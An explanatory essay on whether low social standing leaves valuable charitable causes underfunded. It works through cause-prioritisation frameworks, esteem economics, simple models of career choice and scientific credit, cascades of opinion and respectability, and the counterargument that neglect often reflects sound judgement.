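# Whether low social status leaves valuable causes neglected

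## The claim and the terms it uses

In philanthropy, a cause is a problem that people can give money or work to, such as malaria, factory farming or the safety of advanced AI. Causes attract very unequal amounts of both. Animal shelters and rescue groups in the United States raise about $2.8 billion a year, while groups that campaign for farm animals raise about $90 million for their American work. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) divides each sum by the number of animals concerned, which gives about $431 for every animal that enters a shelter and about one cent for every animal that American farms raise in a year (four cents if one counts only those alive at any one time). Emily Oehlsen was then managing director of Open Philanthropy, a large funder that pays for farm animal work and took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. Oehlsen therefore had a stake in the comparison,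 but the gap is too wide for any plausible correction to close, and Oehlsen thinks the shelter figure is, if anything, too low.

Some of the gap needs no deep explanation. A shelter has to feed and house its animals, whereas one successful campaign can change the cages of millions of hens. Some people suspect a further reason, though. A person who fosters abandoned dogs can mention it at dinner and expect approval. A person who works full time on the living conditions of chickens may get puzzled looks, and may learn to change the subject. If reactions like these steer careers and donations, then some causes get less money, talent and thought than their importance warrants, simply because they bring little respect. That claim has four steps:

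1. Causes differ in standing, meaning the respect they bring, for reasons other than merit.
2. Standing moves resources.
3. The resulting neglect leaves high marginal value, so that one more dollar or one more year of work does unusually much good.
4. People can recognise such causes in advance, and not only in hindsight.

The claim holds only if all four do. Respect might follow merit. If people admire vaccine researchers more than astrologers because vaccines do more good, that difference in standing needs no correcting. Or respect might be arbitrary but have little effect on where resources go. People also choose work for the salary, or because a parent died of the disease they now study, and one rich donor who does not care what others think can fund a small unpopular field alone. Even when disrepute has kept money away from a cause, the next donor may achieve little there, either because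 nobody knows how to make progress or because the disrepute also deters legislators. Finally, many bad ideas also bring their supporters no respect, so a donor who cannot tell the good ones from the bad gains nothing from knowing that some good ones exist.

Two other views conflict with the claim. One is that neglect often reflects sound judgement about which causes deserve support. The other is that the neglect is real and regrettable but has little to do with respect.

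### Standing, neglect and being overlooked

The standing of a cause is how much respect a person gains or loses among peers by working on it or funding it. It depends on who the peers are, so a job at an animal charity can impress a graduate's friends and embarrass the graduate's family. Stigma is negative standing, meaning that a person loses respect by being associated with the cause. A cause can be dull without being stigmatized. Someone who pays for better sewage pipes may not be admired for it, but nobody will think less of them.

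The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit write in *The Economy of Esteem* that the respect people receive depends on their performance, publicity and presentation relative to others. Of these, only performance has much to do with merit. People's standing can therefore differ from their merit, though this doesn't show how often it does.

Neglectedness is how few resources a cause already receives, relative to its size. Oehlsen estimates that philanthropists spend 45 cents fighting lead poisoning for each year of healthy life lost to it. The figure is about a hundred times higher for malaria and tuberculosis, and at least a thousand times higher for cancer. Yet lead poisoning carries no obvious stigma for the people who fight it. Oehlsen attributes the neglect at least partly to geography, because most of the victims live in low- and middle-income countries. So a cause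 can be badly neglected without being disreputable, and a low budget alone is not evidence of low standing.

A cause is underconsidered if people have not examined it on its merits. This differs from a cause that people examined and then rejected, although both may receive equally little money. According to *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, most people end up working on whichever issue first catches their attention, so they leave other issues underconsidered. The biology of ageing is closer to a cause that people examined and rejected. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes ageing as huge in scale and highly neglected, but one reason for the neglect is that many scientists have considered the problem and believe, perhaps wrongly, that it is very hard. The claim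 about low status is mainly about underconsidered causes, because people who avoid a disreputable subject never find out whether it deserves their attention.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The practice of comparing whole causes owes much to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It grew up in the late 2000s around charity evaluation, pledges to donate and careers advice, and took its name in 2011. Its members try to weigh everyone's well-being equally, wherever people live, and many extend this to animals and future generations. They are also willing, at least in principle, to drop one cause for another that does more good. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott note that the movement's moral philosophy and conservative political implications have been widely disparaged. They compare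 its work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and find that claims to technical expertise are central to how its members justify what they do. The framework for comparing causes is one such claim, and it is simple enough to examine part by part.

The framework is meant to estimate marginal value, the good done by one more unit of money or work given to a cause. This can be very different from the value of the work already under way. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and several large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so 80,000 Hours does not expect it to be a top opportunity for the next donor. Causes usually have diminishing returns because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further unit of resources achieves less than the one before.

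Oehlsen illustrates the point with a grantmaker who wants to save children's lives and can fund either malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa or childhood cancer treatment in the United States. Malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, and a year's preventive medicine costs between $5 and $6.50 per child. The grantmaker therefore starts with malaria, funds the cheapest opportunities first and then more expensive ones, and turns to cancer only once the next dollar would save as many children there. At that point, marginal value is equal across the two causes, and moving money between them would not help. In these terms, the third step of the claim is that the world is far from this balance, and that marginal value remains higher in causes that low social status has left short of resources.

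Nobody can observe marginal value directly for a problem such as factory farming, so the framework splits it into three parts that are easier to estimate:

**marginal value = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)**

The first factor, importance, is how much better the world would be for each share of the problem solved. The second, tractability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort, usually a doubling, would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* says a doubling might remove 10 to 100 per cent of the damage for an easy problem, but only 1 per cent for a slow one. The third, neglectedness, is the percentage increase that one extra dollar makes to the field's resources, which is larger when the budget is small. It depends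 only on those resources, because importance already covers the size of the problem. Multiplying the three factors cancels "share solved" and "percentage increase", since each is the denominator of one factor and the numerator of the next. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is marginal value. A year of work can replace the dollar throughout.

Suppose two problems are equally large and equally difficult, and doubling the resources spent on either would solve 10 per cent of it. One field spends $10 million a year and the other spends $1 billion. If returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of resources brings the same benefit, an extra $1 million does about 95 times as much good in the small field. The gain from adding an amount *x* to a budget *R* is then proportional to ln(1 + *x*/*R*), which is ln(1.1), or 0.0953, for the small field and ln(1.001), or 0.0010, for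 the large one. The extra million solves about 1.4 per cent of the small field's problem and about 0.014 per cent of the large field's. The million enlarges the small field by 10 per cent and the large one by 0.1 per cent, but the ratio of benefits is slightly below 100 because returns already diminish a little while the small field absorbs the money.

In *Areas of endeavour*, Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns. He imagines a field with many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several powers of ten, with about as many problems in each tenfold band of difficulty as in the next. Researchers solve the easy ones first, and clearing each band takes about ten times the resources of the band below it. But if hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, each band yields about the same benefit. Every tenfold increase in total resources then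 does the same amount of good as the previous tenfold increase, and every doubling does the same amount of good as the previous doubling.

The argument also holds only if benefits are not too uneven, since one giant discovery would disrupt the smooth curve. It also depends on how people choose their problems. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, in which researchers worked on everything at once. When total resources doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, marginal value fell by a factor of only 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. A smaller budget has less of an advantage in such a field, but Cotton-Barratt doubts that many real fields behave this way, because work in a field tends to open up new questions.

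The approximation of logarithmic returns is least reliable near the beginning and end of a field's development, and the causes at issue here are often near the beginning. It implies that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as the existing budget shrinks towards zero, which cannot be right for a field that has no staff to hire and no projects to pay for. A figure such as 95 is therefore best read as the result of an assumption, and nobody has measured it.

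80,000 Hours credits the framework to Coefficient Giving and developed its own quantitative version with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford that also supplied much of the mathematics. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) gave a formula that precisely defined tractability, which people had until then judged by impression. Many people still use the framework informally, as three questions to ask about a cause. In that form it cannot rank two causes if each does better on a different question, a problem described on the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts. The boundaries between the questions are also vague, which makes it easy to count the same advantage twice.

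The main users do not apply it mechanically. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten. Its scores suggest that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, which it does not believe. It is reasonably confident in a difference of four points (a factor of 100) and treats three points or fewer as a close call, so the 95-fold advantage in the example is close to the smallest it would trust. It also warns that a narrowly drawn problem tends to look better than a broad one ("malaria" beats "global health"), and that neglect is a good sign only if others stay away for bad reasons. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes a shift over the past decade towards importance and somewhat away from tractability, which the funder found hard to predict. The funder now also supports work in crowded fields if the problem is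 big enough.

### Market failure, literal and borrowed

People who make the claim about respect sometimes call the result a market failure, a term with a fairly exact meaning in economics. A decision has private costs and benefits, which fall on the person who makes it, and social ones, which include the effects on everybody else. When the two differ and people consider only their own, the outcome is a misallocation. CORE Econ, a free economics textbook, gives the example of farmers who choose a pesticide without considering the harm it does to neighbouring farms. Prices could in principle correct this by making the farmer pay for the damage. According to CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, market failure occurs when prices convey the wrong information or the relevant markets do not exist.

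A market failure in attention is a misallocation of thought and effort that arises because the respect people earn does not match the good they do. The term "market failure" is partly literal. Respect is a private benefit, and a researcher who picks a topic partly for reputation is responding to it, while most of the good or harm from that choice falls on others. There is also a missing market, because neither hens nor people who are not yet born can pay anyone to study their welfare.

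The rest of the claim relies on an analogy with markets. Brennan and Pettit call esteem an untradable commodity because nobody can buy another person's good opinion or sell their own. A shortage of plumbers raises plumbers' wages, which draws more people into the trade, but no comparable mechanism raises respect for a subject when too few people study it.

The standard of success also changes. Economists call an allocation Pareto inefficient if some change could make at least one person better off without making anyone worse off. Moving money from cancer research to tuberculosis would leave some cancer patients worse off, however much good it did in total. Anyone who calls the present division a failure therefore has to add up gains and losses across different people, and often across species, which requires moral judgements that people disagree about.

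The charity evaluator GiveWell has used a looser version of the same comparison. Its term "broad market efficiency" means how good the world already is at taking up chances to do good. GiveWell first expected this efficiency to be extremely low, then later raised its estimate substantially, though not overwhelmingly. Its question is wider than the one about respect. If donors passed over lead poisoning only because nobody had told them about it, the world would be inefficient in GiveWell's sense, but there would be no market failure in attention.

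## The case that respect draws effort away from valuable causes

### What its defenders argue

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that people do many things for reputation while giving other reasons, and charity is one of his main examples. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Hanson and Kevin Simler describe giving as partly a way to show others that the donor has money to spare and a kind heart. That would explain why people give more when somebody is watching or asks them face to face, and why so few compare charities first. A display also has to be easy to understand, so a gift to a children's hospital works better than one to a campaign on the slaughter of farmed fish, which the donor would have to explain before anyone could admire it.

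Hanson has also pointed to obviously large problems that journalists and academics rarely treat as something to solve. Each generation relearns lessons that billions of people have already learned. People still look for friends, spouses and employers by informal methods that suited their distant ancestors. They also pursue achievements that brought high status when they were young, then find that others no longer value those achievements. Hanson doesn't say that low respect explains this neglect, and it would be a strange explanation for most of these problems, since nobody loses respect by wanting better matchmaking, for example.

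In *Big Scope Status Bias*, Hanson notes that students prefer international business to local business, particle physics to geology, and designing new products to maintaining old ones, even though most of the jobs are in the less glamorous work. He guesses that people admire choices that constrain many other choices, because controlling what others do is a kind of power. If so, grand subjects should attract too many people and modest ones too few.

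This is awkward for Hanson, who has worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics and a new form of government, and has often thought both neglected. He allows that he may be wrong about them. He also suggests that because progress on broad topics benefits everyone, each person leaves the work to others, and that very few people can judge abstract work well enough to praise it. The evidence for the rule is a list of impressions, and students may just find particle physics more interesting. If Hanson is right, however, low status should hurt the upkeep of sewage pipes more than speculation about the far future, which is not what most people who worry about neglected causes expect.

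In *Inadequate Equilibria*, the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) asks when someone can hope to do better than established institutions. He calls part of society "adequate" at a given task if people there have already taken the obvious opportunities. For example, a medical system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if every well-known way of doing so is already in use. People in an inadequate system may still be competing as hard as they can for something else.

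Yudkowsky illustrates this with a toy research system. Some academic will take on any project that yields two citations per day of work, and some funder will pay for any project that buys a year of healthy life for $100. A project that would buy 1,000 healthy years per dollar but earn few citations therefore goes undone. This kind of neglect is easy to undo, because a single academic who is willing to give up citations can take the project and find a funder. A second such academic can then take the next best project, which might buy 500 healthy years per dollar.

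Yudkowsky then supposes that funders want prestige too, and that some funder will always pay $50,000 to be associated with Stephen Hawking. An altruistic academic can no longer find a funder, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified academic, so a few altruists on only one side change nothing. The neglect ends only if altruists on both sides find each other, or if somebody rich enough pays for whole careers. Yudkowsky thinks that individuals who aren't billionaires can rarely fix such a system.

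Yudkowsky adopts the prestige assumption for the sake of the example and cites an argument of Hanson's for it, but he gives no data. He also warns that anyone can invent such a story about almost anything. A later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, describes people who take on a problem expecting to succeed just by doing better at whatever they themselves care about, and then fail. Prestige is only one part of his wider account. He sorts the causes of failure into decision-makers who don't benefit from good decisions, information that one side has and the other lacks, and bad equilibria that no one can escape by acting alone.

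In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, the machine learning researchers Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) advise colleagues on choosing problems that bear on existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They say that a problem is more likely to be neglected if it "is not thought respectable or serious". Their other five reasons for neglect are that the problem concerns values that markets ignore, lies outside most researchers' skills, involves rare but extreme events, does a little harm to each of many people, or concerns the far future. The six reasons often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer the list as advice and do not test it.

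### A model with two causes

None of these writers says how much difference respect makes, or how many people would have to ignore it to end the neglect. A small model helps with both questions. A hundred people choose between two causes, A and B. When *n* people work on a cause, one more person does 100/*n* points of good in A and 300/*n* points in B. Returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier example of two research fields, and B is three times as valuable as A at any size.

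If people care only about the good they do, 25 go into A and 75 into B. One more person would then do 100/25 = 4 points of good in A or 300/75 = 4 points in B. Nobody could do more good by switching, and no other split produces more good in total.

Now suppose that A brings 4 extra points of respect, and that people care as much about a point of respect as about a point of good. At the old split, A offers 4 + 4 = 8 points and B offers only 4, so people move from B to A. They stop moving at 50 and 50, where A offers 2 points of good plus 4 of respect and B offers 6 points of good, although one more person would do three times as much good in B as in A.

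| Extra respect in A | People in A | People in B | Good done by one more person in A | Good done by one more person in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 6 |
| 20 | 86 | 14 | 1.2 | 21.4 |

The total loss is smaller than the last two columns suggest. Everyone's contributions add up to about 1,852 points at the best split and about 1,800 at 50 and 50, a loss of less than 3 per cent. The loss is small because the 25 people who left B were the ones who added least there, and they still do some good in A. It rises to about a fifth when the respect gap is 20 points. So a newcomer can do much more good in one cause than in the other even when the community as a whole is doing nearly as well as it could.

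The obvious remedy, for some people to ignore respect and work on B, at first leaves the number of people in B unchanged. Suppose one person in A stops caring about respect and moves to B, so that B has 51 people and A has 49. B now offers slightly less than 6 points and A slightly more, so somebody in B who does care about respect moves to A, and the split returns to 50 and 50. The same happens each time another person stops caring about respect and moves to B. When 30 people ignore respect, B has those 30 and 20 others.

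B grows only when more than 50 people ignore respect, because by then everyone in B ignores it and newcomers displace no one. When 60 people ignore respect, A has 40 people and B has 60, and one more person would do 2.5 points of good in A or 5 in B. The split is fully corrected only when 75 people ignore respect.

Displacement also reduces what an outsider can achieve. If 100 people who care about respect are split evenly between A and B, a 101st person who joins B might expect to add 6 points. But the others then readjust, so that A gains a net three-quarters of a person and B gains one-quarter. The total rises by 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 points, the same as if the extra person had joined A.

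This weakens the case for entering a cause that is only slightly less respected than its rivals, but the case is stronger for a badly stigmatized one. Few of the people working on such a cause chose it as their most respectable option, so a newcomer displaces few of them. With a respect gap of 20 points, for example, only 14 people work on B, so B starts to grow once more than 14 people ignore respect.

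The model assumes that people know how much good they would do, that they can switch causes freely, and that the respect gap stays the same however many people join. Changing careers is hard in practice, so displacement is probably slower and less complete than in the model. The neglect would end if enough people stopped caring about respect, if people came to give respect according to results, or if employers in B paid workers enough extra to make up for the respect they gave up.

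### What determines the respect

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain how a respect gap might arise. In their model, people do good deeds because they want to help, because somebody pays them, or because of what the deed leads others to believe about them. They call the last motive image motivation. Its strength depends on how visible the deed is, how much the person cares about reputation, and how differently observers think of people who do it and people who don't.

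Suppose generosity is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, and the more generous half give blood. Observers who know this will estimate donors' average generosity at 0.75 and everyone else's at 0.25, a difference of 0.5. If only the most generous tenth give, the averages are 0.95 and 0.45, and the difference is still 0.5. In that case, the fixed respect gap in the two-cause model is a fair simplification. If instead most people are moderately generous and few are extreme, the gap is widest when almost nobody or almost everyone does the good deed. The few who do it are greatly honoured in the first case, and the few who refuse are disgraced in the second.

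Paying people for a good deed can reduce the respect it earns, because observers can't tell whether a paid donor is generous or greedy. People may even do less of it than they did without pay. High salaries in an unpopular cause might therefore lower its standing further.

Image motivation should sometimes repair a cause's low reputation. If only very kind people are willing to work on an unpopular cause, observers who notice this have reason to admire them, and others will want to join. But the few who campaign for farmed fish may be unusually kind, or may merely be unusually willing to look odd. If most are merely willing to look odd, observers who think them odd are right, and the stigma can last even if those observers never consider whether the fish matter.

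### Credit in science

Scientists give one another credit for discoveries, and this credit follows clearer rules than most kinds of respect. In 2011 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren published a model of how credit affects which projects researchers choose. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, a student report by Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), describes the basic version. Each researcher chooses one project and succeeds with some probability. Each project carries credit equal to its importance, which the researchers who succeed at it share equally.

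Suppose two researchers, each certain to succeed at whatever they attempt, can choose between two projects of importance 10 and 4. If both choose the larger project, each gets 5 points of credit. Neither will switch to the smaller one, which would bring only 4, so together they achieve 10 when they could have achieved 14. Credit matches importance exactly, but they still duplicate each other's work because each counts credit that would otherwise go to the other.

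Kleinberg and Oren found two ways to correct this, both of which look unfair. One is to give projects credit out of proportion to their importance. If the credit for the smaller project were raised from 4 to 6, one researcher would move to it. The other is to give researchers unequal shares of a project's credit. If the more eminent researcher got all the credit for the larger project, the other would do better to move to the smaller one and get 4.

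*The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) finds that research communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to get them solved. On an easy problem, a second researcher mostly repeats what the first would have done, but two attempts at a very hard problem are almost twice as likely to succeed as one. Sharing credit equally therefore over-rewards researchers for joining a crowd on easy problems, and hard problems need relatively more credit to attract researchers.

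Extra respect for a subject therefore doesn't prove that effort is misallocated, because the respect might be offsetting another distortion. A field's customs might happen to provide this correction, but nothing in the model guarantees that they will. Designing a correction deliberately would require someone who knows how important and difficult each project is and can change what researchers admire, and nobody is in that position for charitable causes.

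When successful researchers on the same project share credit equally, the best possible division of researchers is at most twice as valuable as the one they settle on. Carmon and colleagues show that this limit depends heavily on sharing. If there are 100 researchers and 100 easy projects, all equally important except one that is very slightly more important, and every successful researcher gets full credit, all 100 choose that project. They then achieve about 1 per cent of what they could have. Fear of being beaten to a result, by contrast, spreads researchers out. When researchers are identical, adding this fear lowers the worst case from a factor of 2 to below 1.5.

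Donors to the same cause probably each get close to full admiration, rather than splitting a fixed amount equally. A person who gives to cancer research doesn't seem much less admirable because a million others gave too. If so, crowding does little to make a popular cause less attractive, and respect could distort charity more than it distorts science.

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, also let scientists stay out of a race altogether. Their example has three scholars who might try to decipher some ancient symbols. Their scientific capital, meaning their ability and resources, is 10 for Alice, 5 for Bob and 4 for Carol. Whoever solves the puzzle first wins a prize *V*, mostly in prestige. A scholar with capital *h*, competing in a race where the entrants' capital adds up to *H*, can expect

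**(V − xd) × h/H − F**

where *d* is the difficulty of the problem, *x* the cost of setting other work aside and *F* the cost of getting started. In the example *V* is 20, *d* is 5, *x* is 1 and *F* is 4. If Alice and Bob enter, Alice can expect 15 × 10/15 − 4 = 6 points and Bob 1. Carol would lose about 0.8 by joining them, so she stays out.

The same formula gives the result for other prizes. If the prize is below 9, nobody tries. Between 9 and 17, Alice probably works alone and takes half a unit of time on average. From 17, Bob joins her and the expected time falls to a third of a unit, and from 24, Carol joins too and it falls to about a quarter. None of these thresholds depends on how much society needs the answer. A vital problem can therefore have no researchers if its prestige is too low, or, if its prestige is too high, several who each put in the effort to start and then largely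 duplicate one another's work. Bergstrom and colleagues have in mind problems that everybody agrees are important. Applying the model to disreputable ones is an extrapolation, but low prestige should deter entrants at least as much there.

These models also assume that credit follows fixed rules. Rubin and Schneider argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that the models leave out important features of how scientists actually attribute credit, and that this affects conclusions about whether the system divides labour well.

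Some data suggest that individual scientists can gain recognition while science as a whole covers fewer topics. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites an analysis by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations, while AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics studied. This could be because credit drew researchers to the same topics, or because AI tools work best on problems with plenty of data. Scientists who adopted the tools early may also have been more successful to begin with.

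### How private reluctance becomes collective neglect

The argument so far assumes that people know what each cause is worth. In practice, they often judge a cause by who else supports it, so a little reluctance can spread to many people.

In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described one way this can happen, which they called an informational cascade. People decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people did, but not why. Suppose a cause is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's evidence points the right way two times out of three. If the first two people both reject the cause, the third should reject it even with favourable evidence, because two apparent signs against it outweigh one in its favour. Everyone after the third person is in the same position.

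With these numbers, if people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, everyone ends up rejecting a good cause about 29 per cent of the time. That is barely better than the one-in-three error rate of a person deciding alone. A hundred people who pooled their evidence would almost never be wrong. Later rejections add no information, because the people who make them have stopped using their own evidence.

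Nobody in this model wants respect, so a cascade can leave a cause underconsidered even without stigma. Stigma makes this worse if people misread it. If the first two people stayed away to avoid embarrassment, their absence isn't evidence about the cause's merits, but a third person who takes it for a considered judgement will stay away too. A cascade may depend on only two people's evidence, so one well-informed newcomer or a published evaluation can overturn it. The rejection of a cause rests on more evidence when many people have studied it openly.

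In a cascade, people come to believe the cause is bad. In other cases, people privately think well of it but keep quiet because they wrongly assume that others disagree. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber documented an example in 2022, when they surveyed about 6,000 Americans on climate policy. Between 66 and 80 per cent of Americans supported major measures such as a carbon tax, depending on the policy, but respondents estimated on average that only 37 to 43 per cent did.

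This shows that people can be badly wrong about each other's views even on a subject that is constantly in the news. It doesn't show that the error reduced spending on climate change, which is already a well-known cause. It may also overstate how much support people would act on, since they can agree with a policy in a survey without having to do anything for it. Still, where people do underestimate each other's support, publishing the real figures or having a few people speak first is an inexpensive remedy. Neither will work if the private support isn't there, as may be the case for the welfare of farmed shrimp.

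Even a public with accurate beliefs can't attend to everything. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued in 1988 that social problems compete for room in newspapers, legislatures, courts, foundations and similar places, which they called public arenas. Each arena has limited capacity, such as a newspaper's columns or a committee's hearings, and individuals have limited compassion to spare beyond their own lives. Problems that seem dramatic, new and culturally familiar tend to win. People in one arena also watch the others, so a problem that makes the front page is more likely to get a hearing.

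Because public attention is limited, some serious problems will go without it, whatever people think of those who work on them. Respect matters only to the extent that it helps decide which ones. The competition for attention partly corrects itself, because audiences tire of problems they hear too much about, and a disaster can put an unfamiliar one at the top of the agenda. But the new problem is not necessarily more important than the one it replaces. When a neglected cause gains attention, it usually takes it from another cause, and a fair estimate of the benefit has to subtract that loss.

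In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter examines why campaigners for human security, the protection of people from violence and deprivation, take up some problems and ignore others. Carpenter argues that a handful of well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. When a body like Human Rights Watch or the International Committee of the Red Cross adopts an issue, smaller groups and donors treat it as a real issue, but they tend to stay away if these bodies decline it. Staff at these organisations consider how much harm an issue involves, but also how it fits their mandate, whether a campaign could succeed and how it would affect their relations with other organisations.

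Autonomous weapons were one of Carpenter's cases. A small group of academics had been calling for limits on them since 2009, though the subject sounded like science fiction to many people. Human Rights Watch published a report on them in November 2012, and an international coalition launched a campaign to ban them the following April. So neglect that depends on gatekeepers can end quickly if one of them reconsiders, or last for decades if none does. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an organisation declined an issue out of embarrassment or because it thought a campaign was unrealistic.

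Reviewers of grant applications have a similar power in science. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016) that randomly assigned reviewers to research proposals. Reviewers gave highly novel proposals lower scores. Random assignment makes it unlikely that these proposals got harsher reviewers by chance, but they may have been less promising on average. Novelty is also different from low status. Still, the experiment supports the claim that new subjects can be at a disadvantage when funding is awarded, even if no reviewer thinks them shameful.

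### How standing can rise and fall

If people judge a cause by its supporters, its standing can change quickly once different people begin to support it. *Respectability Cascades*, a 2019 post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes this process, and he returned to it in *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade*. At first, only people with little reputation to lose will support something taboo. Their support makes it slightly less taboo, so slightly more respectable people can join, and so on. Alexander's example is being openly gay. AI safety may be another, since some famous scientists now endorse concerns that few people once took seriously.

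A small difference in how readily people join can decide whether a group acts. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people in which one will act alone, another will act if one person has already done so, a third needs two, and so on up to a person who needs 99. All 100 end up acting. If the person who needs one predecessor is replaced by somebody who needs two, only the first person acts, even though the two crowds have almost identical opinions. A cause might therefore stay disreputable because it lacks a single moderately respectable supporter, and a good recruit at the right moment could do more for it than many people who are already convinced.

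The process also runs in reverse. Alexander's later post is mainly about how a harmless word becomes an insult. Hostile speakers may at first use the word slightly more often than friendly ones. Once somebody points this out, people who mean no offence stop using it, so the remaining users are mostly hostile and listeners are right to be suspicious. A cause can lose standing in the same way. If some respectable supporters leave after a scandal, those who remain are disproportionately people who don't mind disrepute, which gives the next most respectable supporters a reason to leave too. Alexander admits that he goes along with such changes himself about 70 per cent of the way through, as a compromise between principle and self-preservation.

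Neither kind of cascade depends on a cause's merit. Each new supporter has to care how respectable the cause looks, but need not know whether it is any good, so a worthless cause can gain respectability as easily as a valuable one. An upward cascade also needs supporters at every level of respectability. If a cause has many eccentric admirers and a few secret ones in high office, but nobody in between, its standing can stay low indefinitely.

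## The case that neglect often reflects good judgement

Low social status can leave a good cause short of money, but a cause can also be short of money because it deserves little. The problem may be minor, nobody may know how to solve it, or the people who looked into it may have found the case unconvincing. A donor who sees only a small budget can't tell which explanation is right.

### When other funders are sensible

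In the two-cause model, when nobody cares about respect, 25 people work on A and 75 on B. One more person would do 4 points of good in either cause, even though A has a third as many people as B, because work on A is worth only a third as much.

The same holds for any number of causes. If other funders share a newcomer's values and judge returns accurately, they will move money between causes until the next dollar does equal good in every cause they fund. The newcomer then has no reason to prefer a field because of its size. A cause with no funding is likely to be worse than the rest. Suppose the first person to join a third cause, C, could do only 2 points of good. Nobody joins, because everybody can do 4 points elsewhere, so the most neglected cause is also the worst one.

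The formula for marginal value gives the right answer here if the newcomer's estimates are right, since A's lower importance cancels out its smaller size. But a newcomer who can't tell the two causes apart might assume that one more person does 200/*n* points of good in each. That implies 200/25 = 8 points in A and 200/75 = 2.7 in B, so the newcomer joins A, expecting to do three times as much good there. In fact, one more person would do 4 points of good in either cause. The newcomer ignored the clue that people who knew more had mostly chosen B.

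Problems that look equally important and tractable to a newcomer may still have very different budgets, partly because other funders see merits that the newcomer has missed, and partly because of fashion, habit or respect. If returns are logarithmic, a problem that is ten times as good as it looks and gets ten times the money offers the same marginal value as the others. Only the part of the difference in budgets that is unrelated to merit makes one problem a better use of extra money than another. If that part accounts for a share *s* of the variation in budgets, a problem with a hundredth of another's budget should typically have 100 to the power *s* times its marginal value.

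| Share of the variation unrelated to merit | Typical advantage of a field with a hundredth of the budget |
|---|---|
| All of it | 100 times |
| Half | 10 times |
| A tenth | 1.6 times |
| None | No advantage |

The table measures variation by the variance of the budgets' logarithms, and assumes that hidden merits and distortions are independent and follow bell curves on that scale. The earlier 95-fold advantage of a $10 million field over a $1 billion one depended on the two problems really being equally large and difficult. If they only look equal, and half the variation in budgets reflects merits that outsiders can't see, the advantage is closer to tenfold. Nobody has measured that share, and it surely differs between causes such as medical research and fish welfare.

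A difference in values has a simpler effect. Suppose other people care only about doing good, but value the good done in B at half of what the newcomer does. They think one more person there would do 150/*n* points of good, so they settle at 40 people in A and 60 in B, where one more person would do 2.5 points in either cause by their values. By the newcomer's values, one more person in B would do 300/60 = 5 points. The newcomer can therefore do twice as much good in B as in A, because others value B half as much. But B still has more people, so a newcomer who looked for the smaller field would choose wrongly.

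It therefore makes more sense to look for causes that other people undervalue than for those they fund least. *Everything is neglected*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests looking at groups on the edge of a donor's circle of concern, since they tend to get less than others. The post also argues that nearly every cause gets less funding than it ideally should. The useful comparison is among the causes a donor is choosing between.

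People who make the claim about respect can accept all of this, because a respect gap is one way in which other funders' aims can differ from the newcomer's. In the two-cause model, the gap of 4 points moved the split to 50 and 50, which is how people would have divided themselves if they had cared only about good and undervalued B by a factor of three. So the equalisation argument doesn't refute the claim, but it does mean that defenders of the claim need evidence that the respect gap exists and that too few funders ignore it. A small budget isn't evidence of either. The equalisation argument is strongest among causes that effective altruists already support, where donors have similar values and read the same research.

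### When silence is evidence

Newcomers have to infer much of what other funders know about a neglected cause from the fact that nobody works on it or recommends it. How much they should conclude from this depends on who would have spoken up if the cause were good.

In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg recalls telling a friend that extreme poverty had fallen greatly over two decades. The friend denied it, saying he would have heard. Goldberg thinks this kind of reasoning is often sound. For example, a sports fan who has heard nothing about a star player being traded can reasonably conclude that the player is staying. The friend's reasoning failed because the fall in poverty got little news coverage.

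Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, discuss five conditions that Goldberg sets for such an inference. A source must exist, it must cover the subject reliably, and it must have had enough time to find out and report. It must also have stayed silent, and the listener must be someone its report would have reached. For a charitable cause, the source might be academics, foundations or aid workers, and reliable coverage is usually the condition in doubt.

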